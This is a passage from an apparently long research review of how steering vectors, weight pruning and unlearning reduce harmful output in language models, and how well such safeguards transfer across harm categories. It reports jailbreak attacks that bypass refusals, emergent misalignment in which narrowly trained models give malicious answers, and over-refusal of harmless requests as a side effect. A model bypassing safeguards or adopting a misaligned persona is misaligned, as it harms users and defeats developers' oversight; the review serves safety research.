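| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | Matched | 80% → 0% | 1.07 → 0.50 | 2.93 → 1.95 |
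| | Everyday | 80% → 0% | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

These are the best results across the layers tried, with at most 50 questions per category. The "matched" rows repeat the figures in the 2024 paper, so the two papers count as one experiment here.

The most surprising result is for physical harm on Llama 2. A steering vector built with carefully matched harmless questions left 55% of answers unsafe, while one built with unrelated everyday instructions left none. Taken at face value, this means more specific harmless examples made the safeguard worse.

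Some of the drop to zero in unsafe answers may instead come from damage to the model's ability to write sentences. Ghosh and colleagues print four randomly chosen Llama 2 answers steered with everyday data. Three of them, two for hate and violence and one for physical harm, are meaningless strings of "and", "the" and "of". Those are the two categories in which unsafe answers disappeared. The fourth answer, for adult content, is readable, and 60% of answers in that category stayed unsafe. The helpfulness score didn't reflect the damage, since it rose in both categories where unsafe answers disappeared.

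The everyday vector is probably also longer, because harmful questions differ from everyday instructions in topic and wording as well as in harm. The method doesn't rescale the vectors, so the same multiplier would push the model further with the longer one. A matched vector with a larger multiplier might have had the same effect, including the broken text.

The case for everyday data is stronger on Llama 3. There, both kinds of vector eliminated unsafe answers in every category, but the vectors made from everyday data left the text more coherent.

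The other dataset, BeaverTails, supplied 150 to 200 test prompts per category, and its general "safe" prompts served as the harmless examples. On Llama 2, the share of unsafe answers fell from 80% to 58% for child abuse, from 83% to 48% for terrorism and organized crime, and from 57% to 32% for hate speech. On Llama 3, it fell below 4% in all three categories, again with some loss of coherence.

A refinement called *guided* steering reduced that loss. GPT-4 first labels the model's own answers, and an activation counts as unsafe only if it led to an unsafe answer. For terrorism on Llama 3, Ghosh and colleagues report 7.3% unsafe answers with guided vectors and 3.3% with unguided ones. But helpfulness after steering was 1.79 with guided vectors instead of 0.60, and coherence was slightly higher than without steering.

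### The missing comparison

None of this shows that steering vectors need to be specific to a category. A steering vector has a harmful side and a harmless side, and either can be specific or general. Ghosh and colleagues varied only the harmless side. They always took the harmful side from a single category, so they never tested a vector that pooled several harms.

The researchers also compared their vectors with two other steering methods. On the chat version of Llama 2, their vectors left 7.3% of answers to child abuse prompts unsafe, while the other methods left 14% and 31.3%. But the researchers gave all three methods the same data, so they tested ways of extracting a vector, not whether specific vectors work better than general ones. The experiments show that a category vector can cut harmful output in its own category, but not how a pooled vector would compare.

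### Eleven refusal vectors with nearly the same effect

Joad and colleagues did compare many vectors on the same prompts, though their vectors make a model refuse instead of answering safely. They built one vector for each of 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six types concern harm or safety policy:

- hate speech
- help with crimes
- inappropriate topics
- unqualified professional advice
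- two broader sets of unsafe requests, one of which comes from the dataset WildGuardMix and mixes many harms

Four more types have nothing to do with harm. They cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The remaining type is over-refusal.

These vectors typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but in Gemma, the model for which the researchers give every pair, the harm categories are much closer to one another than to the rest. Hate speech and crime have a cosine of 0.92, and the six pairs among hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and advice average 0.81. The low values mostly involve refusals unrelated to harm, such as 0.13 between the WildGuardMix vector and the one for incomplete requests. Sampling error can't explain this pattern, because vectors from different samples of the same type had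 average cosines of at least 0.95. The difference remains large even allowing for the shared harmless baseline, which inflates such figures.

The researchers then added each vector to the model while it answered 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. With nearly all the vectors, the model refused almost everything. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The clearest exception was the vector for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of 65% to 70% in Llama and about 50% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the vectors act as one control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

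### Does the result hold at lower strengths?

If every vector pushes refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts close to 100%, the vectors will look identical whether or not they work the same way. No developer would deploy a model that refuses almost everything. The researchers' stated rule was to choose the lowest strength that reached 90% refusal of harmful prompts while limiting over-refusal. In Gemma, nearly every vector passed 90% at a strength of 10, but the main results use a strength of 100.

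Their appendix gives Gemma's refusal rates at four steering strengths. The table below groups these rates into those for the six harm vectors and those for the four vectors unrelated to harm. It leaves out the over-refusal vector.

| Strength | Harm vectors: harmful prompts refused | Harm vectors: harmless prompts refused | Other vectors: harmful prompts refused | Other vectors: harmless prompts refused |
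|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 97–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

The vectors differ at intermediate strengths. At a strength of 30, the advice vector made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless prompts, while the vector for incomplete requests made it refuse 38%.

This doesn't refute the single knob, because some vectors may simply turn it further than others. Suppose that only the shared part g affects whether the model refuses. All the vectors have length 1, so adding one at strength α moves the activation along g by

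α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the vector and g. Two vectors at different angles would then produce the same series of trade-offs, but one would need more strength to reach each point. The Gemma figures partly fit this account. The crime vector at strength 30 led to refusal of 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts. The vector for requests that treat the model as a person gave 100% and 66% at strength 60, so it needed about twice the strength for nearly the same result. The advice vector fits less well. It is less similar than the crime vector to the WildGuardMix vector (0.51 against 0.73), yet it caused more over-refusal at the same strength.

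Refusals of harmful prompts are still near their maximum in all of these figures. The results for Llama at low strengths avoid that problem. Without steering, Llama refused 44% of harmful and 26% of harmless prompts. At a strength of 1, the six harm vectors raised these rates to 56–60% and 30–33%. The four unrelated to harm reached only 46–55% on harmful prompts, with about the same over-refusal. The harm vectors were therefore almost interchangeable, and slightly better than the others. (These figures need some caution. The table lists an accuracy of 71% for the unsteered model, but its refusal rates imply 59%.)

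There is no sign that pooling harms made the steering vector worse at causing refusal. At strength 30 in Gemma, the mixed WildGuardMix vector made the model refuse 97% of harmful prompts and 59% of harmless ones, while the four vectors for named categories made it refuse 98–99% and 60–82%. In Llama at strength 1, the mixed vector's results fell within the range of the other four.

The study tested every vector on the same mixed set of prompts, so the results don't show whether a specific vector works better than a general one on the harm it was made for, such as a hate speech vector on hate speech.

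### A shared core and a tail of specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to explain why such different vectors have similar effects. For each type of refusal, they looked for features that were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered.

They found a core of features common to all 11 types and a tail of features that appear in only one or a few. They listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each type in Gemma's layer 20, and 893 features were on all 11 lists. On this account, each refusal vector is a different mixture of the same core plus a few features of its own, and the core determines whether the model refuses while the tail affects how it refuses.

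The figure of 893 probably overstates the overlap. Sparse autoencoders are designed so that only a few features are active at any one token. A list of 1,000 features may therefore include many that are almost never active, and ties among these could put the same ones on every list. The features are also hard to name. GPT-4 described one feature as "Malware and doxxing requests" when given crime prompts, and as requests to translate or transcribe attached media when given prompts beyond the model's abilities.

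A steering test gives better support. For each harm type, the researchers averaged the directions of only the top 10 features and added the result to Gemma. At a medium strength, where refusal rates were well below 100%, the vectors for the harm types had accuracies of 56.5% to 64% on the 200 test prompts, and the WildGuardMix vector had 59.5%. With so few prompts, differences of that size could be due to chance.

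The choice of vector has a clearer effect on how refusals are worded. When the researchers steered Gemma with the vector for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals cited its limits as an AI. When a model steered this way was asked how to steal money from an old lady, its response was that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the vector for unqualified advice, the response was that theft is illegal and that the model wasn't a lawyer. The differences between the harm vectors are much smaller. For all six, in all three models, the most common reason for refusing was that the request was unsafe or unethical, so a developer who picks the hate speech vector over the crime vector would mostly get the same kind of refusal.

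### Evidence from removing directions

If refusals share a common component, a direction computed from mixed categories should capture more of it than a direction computed from one. Joad and colleagues tested this by ablation and report that removing the mixed direction affected far more refusals than removing most of the single-category ones. This suggests that a single-category direction can trigger refusal without containing everything refusal depends on.

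The paper's detailed results are less clear-cut than its summary. The text describes the single-type directions as transferring poorly, but in Qwen three of the 11 affected about half or more of the refusals tested. It also describes a safety direction whose removal has a broad effect, but the table shows only a small effect for the WildGuardMix direction. The figures in the row labeled as mixed match the appendix's figures for directions built in other ways, and the appendix's averages for the mixed directions are only about half as large. Those averages still exceed most of the single-type results in every model, so the main finding holds in a weaker form.

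### Why image generation gives a different answer

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* compares a general vector with specific ones, and its results favor the specific ones. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs of image descriptions in six categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. The descriptions in each pair show nearly the same scene. In one pair, the first describes a man lying still on a sidewalk and the second describes a bloodied corpse lying there. The researchers averaged the differences over all pairs to get a global vector v, and within each category to get a category vector v_c.

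They computed the vectors in a language model, converted them for use in an image generator, and also computed vectors directly in the generator's own text encoder, the part that reads the prompt. During generation they added

h′ = h + α Σ w_c v_c

where the weight w_c sets how much each category counts. One version gave every category the same weight. Another, called the oracle, used the test set's own labels to select the right category for each prompt.

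With the image generator Flux1-Schnell, the oracle version produced fewer harmful images than the global vector, and its images matched their descriptions about as well. Equal weights gave results in between. The comparison appears only in charts, so the exact size of the gain isn't available.

The benefit depends on knowing the category. If N_c of the N pairs belong to category c, the global vector is

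v = Σ (N_c / N) v_c

so it is already a weighted average of the category vectors. When each category has the same number of pairs, equal weights simply give back the global vector, apart from any changes in the conversion between models. Specific vectors can add something only if the system chooses among them, and the oracle made that choice with perfect information. A real classifier would sometimes choose wrongly.

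The study also tested a random vector as a control, which the text experiments lacked. In Flux1-Schnell, a global vector computed in the generator itself cut the harmful rate from 30.7% to 8.5%, while a random one cut it only to 28.1%. In another generator, Z-Image-Turbo, the random vector cut the rate from 30.4% to 17.1%, and images matched their descriptions less well. Disrupting a model can evidently make its output look safer, as probably happened with Llama 2's meaningless answers.

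The two studies probably disagree because one steers refusal and the other steers image content. A model can refuse any harmful request in the same way, so a vector only has to trigger one response. Making an image safe requires a different change for each harm, such as removing blood or adding clothes.

The toy model from the first section illustrates this. Harmless prompts average (1, 1) and malware requests average (3, 2), so the malware vector is (2, 1). The pooled vector is (2, 0). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is high. Adding either vector raises that number by 2, so the category part of the malware vector has no effect on refusal. If both vectors are scaled to the same length, the pooled vector raises the first number slightly more, because none of its length goes into the second number. If the goal is instead to turn a malware request into a harmless one, the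 malware vector works better. Subtracting it from the malware average gives (1, 1), the harmless average, while subtracting the pooled vector gives (1, 2).

Category-wise steering of text also aims to change content, so by this reasoning a pooled vector should do worse than a specific one. A test would compare a pooled vector with category vectors of the same length, on the same prompts, and check that the answers are still readable.

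## Does protection built from one harm carry over to others?

If a safeguard built only from examples of malware also reduces hate speech, the developer needs fewer safeguards. The steering experiments in the previous section didn't test whether protection carries over like this. To test it properly, researchers would build a safeguard from one category of harm, leave out any example that also belongs to a second category, and measure the effect on the second.

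In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They found that removing a tiny set of weights identified using one kind of harm also reduced harmful output of other kinds.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

The researchers start with harmful requests and the harmful answers that a model gives once they have bypassed its refusals. For a request x and an answer y, the loss is

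L = −log p(y | x)

which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Each weight W then gets a score, averaged over all the examples:

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

The score estimates what would happen if the weight were zero, because to a first approximation

L(W = 0) ≈ L(W) − I(W)

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers. Weights with positive scores make harmful answers less likely, so the researchers leave them unchanged.

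Some of the weights that support harmful answers also help the model write ordinary sentences. To protect these, the researchers score every weight again on Alpaca instructions, from which they have filtered anything related to safety. This time they ignore the sign, since a large effect in either direction marks a weight worth keeping. They then subtract one set from the other:

removed weights = (top share q on harmful answers) − (top share p on ordinary answers)

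They used 412 examples of each kind, and chose p and q to make harmful answers rare with little loss of accuracy on trivia questions. The procedure sets only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

### From one category to another

To test transfer across categories, Orgad and colleagues had a language model label each harmful request with one or more categories. For transfer from malware to privacy violation, for example, they dropped requests for malware that steals personal data and checked the rest by hand. The test questions came from a different dataset, from which they also removed overlapping questions. They disabled refusal during the test, so extra refusals alone were unlikely to explain a drop in harmful output.

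Transfer was strong for almost all pairs of categories. Removing the weights identified using malware substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The sets of weights identified using different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

Several controls support this result. Removing a random set of weights of the same number and similar size did almost nothing. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful output less, especially under the strongest attack. When the researchers applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, trivia accuracy and harmful output fell together, roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't cleanly remove every ability it targets.

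The trivia comparison is weaker evidence about what the harms share. Trivia answers are short facts, while harmful answers tend to be long and often come as numbered steps, so some of the shared weights may support the length and format of the answers rather than their harmfulness. Subtracting the Alpaca weights should remove many of these weights, but perhaps not all. The test also used only one category at a time as the source, so it doesn't show how much protection a developer loses by using malware alone instead of a pool of harms.

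### How much protection, and at what price

Orgad and colleagues graded answers with a classifier that gives 0 for a refusal or a harmless answer and 1 for a fully useful harmful one. On new questions, with refusal disabled and the strongest attack applied, removing the weights found from mixed harms lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The two larger models, Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, ended at 0.13 and 0.46. Reductions were larger on requests from the dataset used to find the weights, where Llama's score fell by 82% with at most a five-point loss in trivia accuracy and by 97% with at most a ten-point loss. Removing the weights did reduce harmful output, but the strongest attack still got a good deal of it from two of the three models.

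The altered models often answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense when they couldn't refuse. As the previous section described, steering had the same effect on Llama 2, but here the damage was mostly limited to harmful topics. Answers to trivia questions were about as coherent as before.

The main drawback was over-refusal, which general benchmarks mostly failed to detect. The researchers wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject on which models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of the harmless questions before the change and 70.1% after it. The Qwen models still refused fewer than 2%, but they began many answers with an apology (73.0% for the 14B model and 45.9% for the 32B model). A safeguard that carries over to other harms can therefore also affect how models respond to harmless requests on related subjects.

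### The role of alignment training

Orgad and colleagues also compared models before and after *alignment training*, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output they could get without lowering the model's trivia accuracy by more than five points. "Refusal disabled" means they had also removed the model's ability to refuse.

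| Model | Refusal intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment | 47.5% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B, before instruction training | 18.3% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B, after instruction training without explicit safety training | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, before alignment | 37.1% | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
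| OLMo 3 7B, after training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After alignment training, the researchers could remove harmful output with much less damage to other abilities. In OLMo, training on example answers first gave the model refusals that the procedure could strengthen, but most of the benefit disappeared when refusal was unavailable. The benefit survived without refusal only after the model had then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The procedure greatly reduced harmful output in the Qwen models even before their official alignment stage, but these models already refused many requests, so they had probably seen similar data earlier.

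Alignment training also involves additional training, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effects of the two. Their results also depended on model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, they couldn't separate harmful output from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so with significant side effects at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

These comparisons mixed different types of harm, so they show that alignment training separates harmful output from useful output, but not that it brings malware and hate speech closer together.

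### Unlearning from a hundred questions

Earlier evidence for transfer came from unlearning harmful answers rather than knowledge of a whole subject. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly split 200 harmful questions from the benchmark HarmBench, training models on 100 and testing them on the other 100. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, but no jailbreaks.

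They compared ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to answer harmful questions with refusals, with methods that also or instead suppress the harmful answers:

- *RMU* pushes the model's activations on harmful answers toward a random vector.
- *Circuit Breaker* pushes those activations to be at right angles to what they were.
- *Safe Unlearning* directly lowers the probability of the harmful answers while also teaching refusals.

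The table gives harmful response rates for Llama 3.1 8B under hand-written jailbreaks and under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps revising its prompt. "Seen" questions were in the training set. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model refused.

| Method | Hand-written, seen | Hand-written, unseen | PAIR, seen | PAIR, unseen | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
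| No defense | 65.4% | 67.8% | 67% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 54.3% | 66% | 69% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 4.0% | 3.9% | 7% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.1% | 0.8% | 14% | 15% | 29.6% |

The three methods that suppress harmful answers protected against unseen questions almost as well as against the questions in their training data. Zhang and colleagues call this the *ripple effect*. Over-refusal varied widely, and protection carried over even when over-refusal rose little. Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning gave similar protection, but Circuit Breaker raised over-refusal by about one point and Safe Unlearning raised it by 26.

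Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between ordinary safety training and the other methods to whether a method acts on questions or answers. A jailbreak changes the question a great deal, so a model that has learned to spot harmful questions may miss it, but the answer stays much the same. Harmful answers to different questions also have similar activations and often include the same steps. For instance, answers about two quite different crimes both included using false identity documents, and unlearning that step from one lowered its probability in the other. Stock openings such as "Here are some steps" became very unlikely after harmful questions, but the model still used similar openings for a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan.

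The paper's title suggests that unlearning theft can also make a model forget bomb-making. The main experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers split the data randomly by question rather than by category. The training half already included illegal weapons and an attack on a city's water supply, and the test half included smuggling a bomb and sabotaging a high-security laboratory. So the table shows that training on a hundred varied examples can protect against other questions of broadly similar kinds. That is useful to someone building a general-purpose safeguard, but it provides little evidence about whether a safeguard built from one category would protect against others.

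### Where transfer is weak

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing across categories with AIR-Bench, a benchmark whose 16 risk categories come from regulations and company policies. They attacked the Llama model after Safe Unlearning with 15 questions from each category. Many of the failures in discrimination, child harm and hate were subtle. One prompt asked the model to sort people's profiles by nationality, which can produce a biased answer even if it contains no forbidden fact or instruction. Such an answer shares few steps or phrases with an answer about making a weapon, so unlearning one would probably have little effect on the other.

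Failures in privacy, sexual content, violence and extremism, and operational misuse often depended on context. A chemical sprayer can be a farm tool or a weapon, and whether a dating script for young adults is acceptable depends on the policy. Some of these cases may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful more than a failure of protection to carry over. Each category had 15 questions, so one answer changes its harmful rate by almost seven percentage points.

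A related weakness appeared in the HarmBench results. The questions that still got through tended to ask for persuasive writing, such as an article claiming that the death toll of a genocide was exaggerated. There are far more ways to write a dishonest article than to build a particular bomb, too many for a hundred training examples to cover.

This seems to conflict with Orgad and colleagues' finding that weights from malware also reduce hate speech. The most likely explanation is that the requests differed. They tested openly harmful requests and used a classifier that gives higher scores to specific, useful compliance, while many of the AIR-Bench failures involved requests whose harm was implicit. If so, protection carries over across categories when requests look harmful, but carries over poorly to requests that look like ordinary tasks.

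Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested this kind of transfer in image generation. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, they used a sparse autoencoder to learn steering features from six categories (self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence and harassment), then applied them to a seventh, sexual content. They kept the encoder, which turns activations into features, and retrained only the decoder, which turns features back into activations, using a small amount of data on sexual content.

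The full method reduced the share of unsafe images for sexual prompts from 16.5% to 8.0% in the generator FLUX.1 Dev, and from 29.6% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The safeguard had already been given some examples of this new category, so the results are evidence that it can be adapted with little effort, not that it protects against a harm for which it has no examples. The table compares a simpler version of the method before and after adaptation, showing the share of unsafe images from FLUX.1 Dev with steering at different points in the network.

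| Where the steering acts | Sexual prompts, before adaptation | Sexual prompts, after | All prompts, before adaptation | All prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.5% | – | 24.7% | – |
| Text encoder | 13.9% | 12.9% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| Middle layers | 16.2% | 11.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Late layers | 15.9% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 24.4% |

Before adaptation, only the text encoder version noticeably reduced sexual images. The middle layers barely helped with any category before adaptation, but gave the best result after it. In the late layers, adapting to sexual content made the overall result worse. Xue and colleagues suggest that features there are too closely tied to the details of the picture.

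The gains also depend on the measure. The researchers generated ten images per prompt, and without steering, 44.6% of sexual prompts produced at least one unsafe image. With the simpler version, that figure was 50% to 51% before adaptation and 43% to 47% after it, so the safeguard would have made little difference to a user who kept trying. The full method, which also chooses where and how to steer, lowered the figure to 30.3%.

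### Transfer can be stronger in one direction

Safety training against malware might also protect against hate speech without the reverse being true. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clear asymmetry between refusing because the model doesn't know the answer and refusing because the request is unsafe.

They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and form the same within each set. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of a real person. The other two were harmless versions of these that the model could answer. Because each refusal type has its own baseline, the common-baseline effect from the section on directions doesn't inflate the similarity between them. Their difference-in-means vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79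 at the layer where they were most alike, which is good evidence that they share a component.

The researchers then trained a probe to tell one type of refusal prompt from its harmless versions and tested it on the other type. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests | 82–86% |
| Unsafe requests | Unknown answers | 81–86% |
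| Unknown answers | Unknown answers | 95–96% |
| Unknown answers | Unsafe requests | 58–63% |

The probe for unsafe requests worked about as well on unknown answers as on unsafe requests, but the probe for unknown answers did only a little better than chance on unsafe requests. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted this difference.

Son and colleagues think that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. A simpler possibility is that the probe for unknown answers relied on an easier cue, such as the invented names those prompts often contain. Such names would identify those prompts very accurately but wouldn't help detect dangerous requests. Similarly, a safeguard built from a harm with distinctive vocabulary could score very well on that harm but transfer badly to others, so its accuracy on the original harm doesn't show how far the protection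 will carry over.

Adding either vector to the activations generally made the models refuse more, though the effect was strong in Llama and small in Gemma. The part specific to each type mainly affected the reason the models gave for refusing, as Joad and colleagues also found. Son and colleagues studied only one safety type, so they did not test whether transfer between harm categories is this lopsided.

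### Harmful training spreads too

If different harms rely on the same mechanisms in a model, training it to be harmful in one narrow way should also affect its behavior elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, when they trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment with several other kinds of training data, with reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. They compared activations before and after the harmful training and found several features that correspond to a "misaligned persona", a type of character the model can imitate. A feature for a toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly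 and could be used to predict which models would show it. On this account, narrow training strengthens a general character the model already had, rather than teaching it many separate harms.

Orgad and colleagues studied the same effect by removing weights. They trained a model on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, used its answers to find the responsible weights, and removed those weights from the original model. When they then trained the altered model on the same advice, it still learned to give bad advice on that subject but gave fewer misaligned answers to other questions. In most cases, removing the weights found from one subject also limited the spread from another.

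As evidence about safeguards, this has an important limit. Removing the weights behind answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Volunteering malicious advice and complying with a request for malware therefore seem to rely on largely different weights, even though each problem spreads across subjects.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, and they report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared. A sudden change of direction in the trained weights, which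 earlier work had treated as a sign of emergent misalignment, appeared only in the first round.

Despite their paper's title, Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial spread. Their objection applies mainly to recovery and to the internal sign. Answer length is unlikely to explain all of the spread, because they tested one model and mostly one dataset, while Wang and colleagues found the spread under many conditions. Checking answer length matters more for claims of easy repair, such as Wang and colleagues' report that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment. Rao and colleagues also saw little change on a standard set of harmful requests, which fits the finding that emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests are largely separate problems.

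### Recognizing, refusing and producing harm

A safeguard can change whether a model recognizes harm, whether it refuses, or whether it can produce a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues tested how far these abilities depend on each other by removing the weights for producing harmful answers and measuring the other abilities. For the first three rows of the table, they bypassed refusal to see what the model could still do.

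| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Correct when asked whether a request is harmful | 98.5% → 84% | 99.5% → 89% |
| Quality of explanations of the harm, 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refuses to explain the harm | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Refuses to say whether a request is harmful | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |

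The change reduced the models' ability to produce harmful answers far more than their ability to recognize or explain harm. The researchers describe recognition as largely intact, which is fair relative to the loss in production, but the smaller losses still matter in practice. Llama labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful after the change, up from 2%. Both models also refused almost every request to explain a harm unless the researchers bypassed refusal. A company that wanted a model to help its moderators but not write harmful material would get one that still had the relevant knowledge but usually refused to use it.

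The evidence for transfer in producing harmful answers is good when the requests are openly harmful but weak when the harm is implicit. Refusal transfers most easily, as Joad and colleagues showed with their vectors, but it also spreads to harmless requests.

Recognition of harm is the least certain to carry over. The probes of Shah and colleagues were much less accurate on new data, and those of Son and colleagues transferred well in only one direction. Recognition may not be a separate part of every model. Orgad and colleagues could remove it from Qwen while leaving most other abilities intact, but in Llama they couldn't remove it without also damaging trivia accuracy and the coherence of the text. A developer therefore has to test separately whether a malware detector also catches hate speech and whether a model trained to refuse malware requests also declines to write hate speech.

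## Can dangerous knowledge be removed one subject at a time?

Developers can largely remove dangerous knowledge one subject at a time. Researchers have removed much of what language models know about dangerous biology or hacking with little loss of general knowledge, but the models often lose harmless knowledge of neighboring subjects too. Further training can also bring the dangerous knowledge back, though this works much less well if the developer kept that knowledge out of the model from the start or confined it to a removable part.

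### Knowledge and ways of responding

The pruning and ripple-effect experiments in the previous section changed how models answer harmful requests, but the pruned models kept much of the underlying knowledge. Removing knowledge is a different task. A model that doesn't know how to modify a virus can't explain it to an attacker who gets past its refusals.

There may be no general-purpose way to remove dangerous knowledge. Harmful answers share features, such as step-by-step compliance with a bad request, but a fact about a virus's genes and a technique for exploiting a software bug have little in common except that someone could misuse both. The fact about the virus may also help to make a vaccine, so nothing in the fact itself marks it as unsafe, and somebody has to specify which subject to remove. Removing a subject would do little to prevent hate speech, because writing it takes no rare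 knowledge.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate problems that need different training objectives. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) proposes a method to combine erasing knowledge with refusal.

### The WMDP benchmark and the RMU method

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through refusal rules. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

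A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that precedes or is closely related to the dangerous material, such as expert-level virology, and had specialists remove any sensitive questions. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. A model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the removal extended to more dangerous facts within the same subject.

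Their unlearning method, RMU, appeared in the previous section as a way to suppress harmful answers. Here it acts on texts about a subject. Let h(t) be the original model's activation at token t in one chosen layer, and h′(t) the activation of the model in training. The *forget set* F contains text on the dangerous subject, and the *retain set* R contains ordinary text. RMU minimizes

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

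L_forget = average of |h′(t) − c·u|² over tokens in F

L_retain = average of |h′(t) − h(t)|² over tokens in R

where u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout, c sets how large the new activations should be, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't make sense of. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

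The forget set alone determines which subject the method removes. For biology it consisted of research papers, and for cybersecurity it consisted of passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code. To remove both subjects, Li and colleagues alternated between the two sets.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
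| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Zephyr's small drop on MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, and the losses were larger in some of them. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security. The MMLU questions in those two subjects are introductory, so the model lost harmless basic knowledge along with the dangerous material.

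Part of the cause was the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles on many topics and so gave the model little indication of which virology to keep. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, because training on closely related text partly restored the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

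### Keeping a subject out of the training data

RMU leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, and later work found that the knowledge returns easily. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a routine way to make models cheaper to run.

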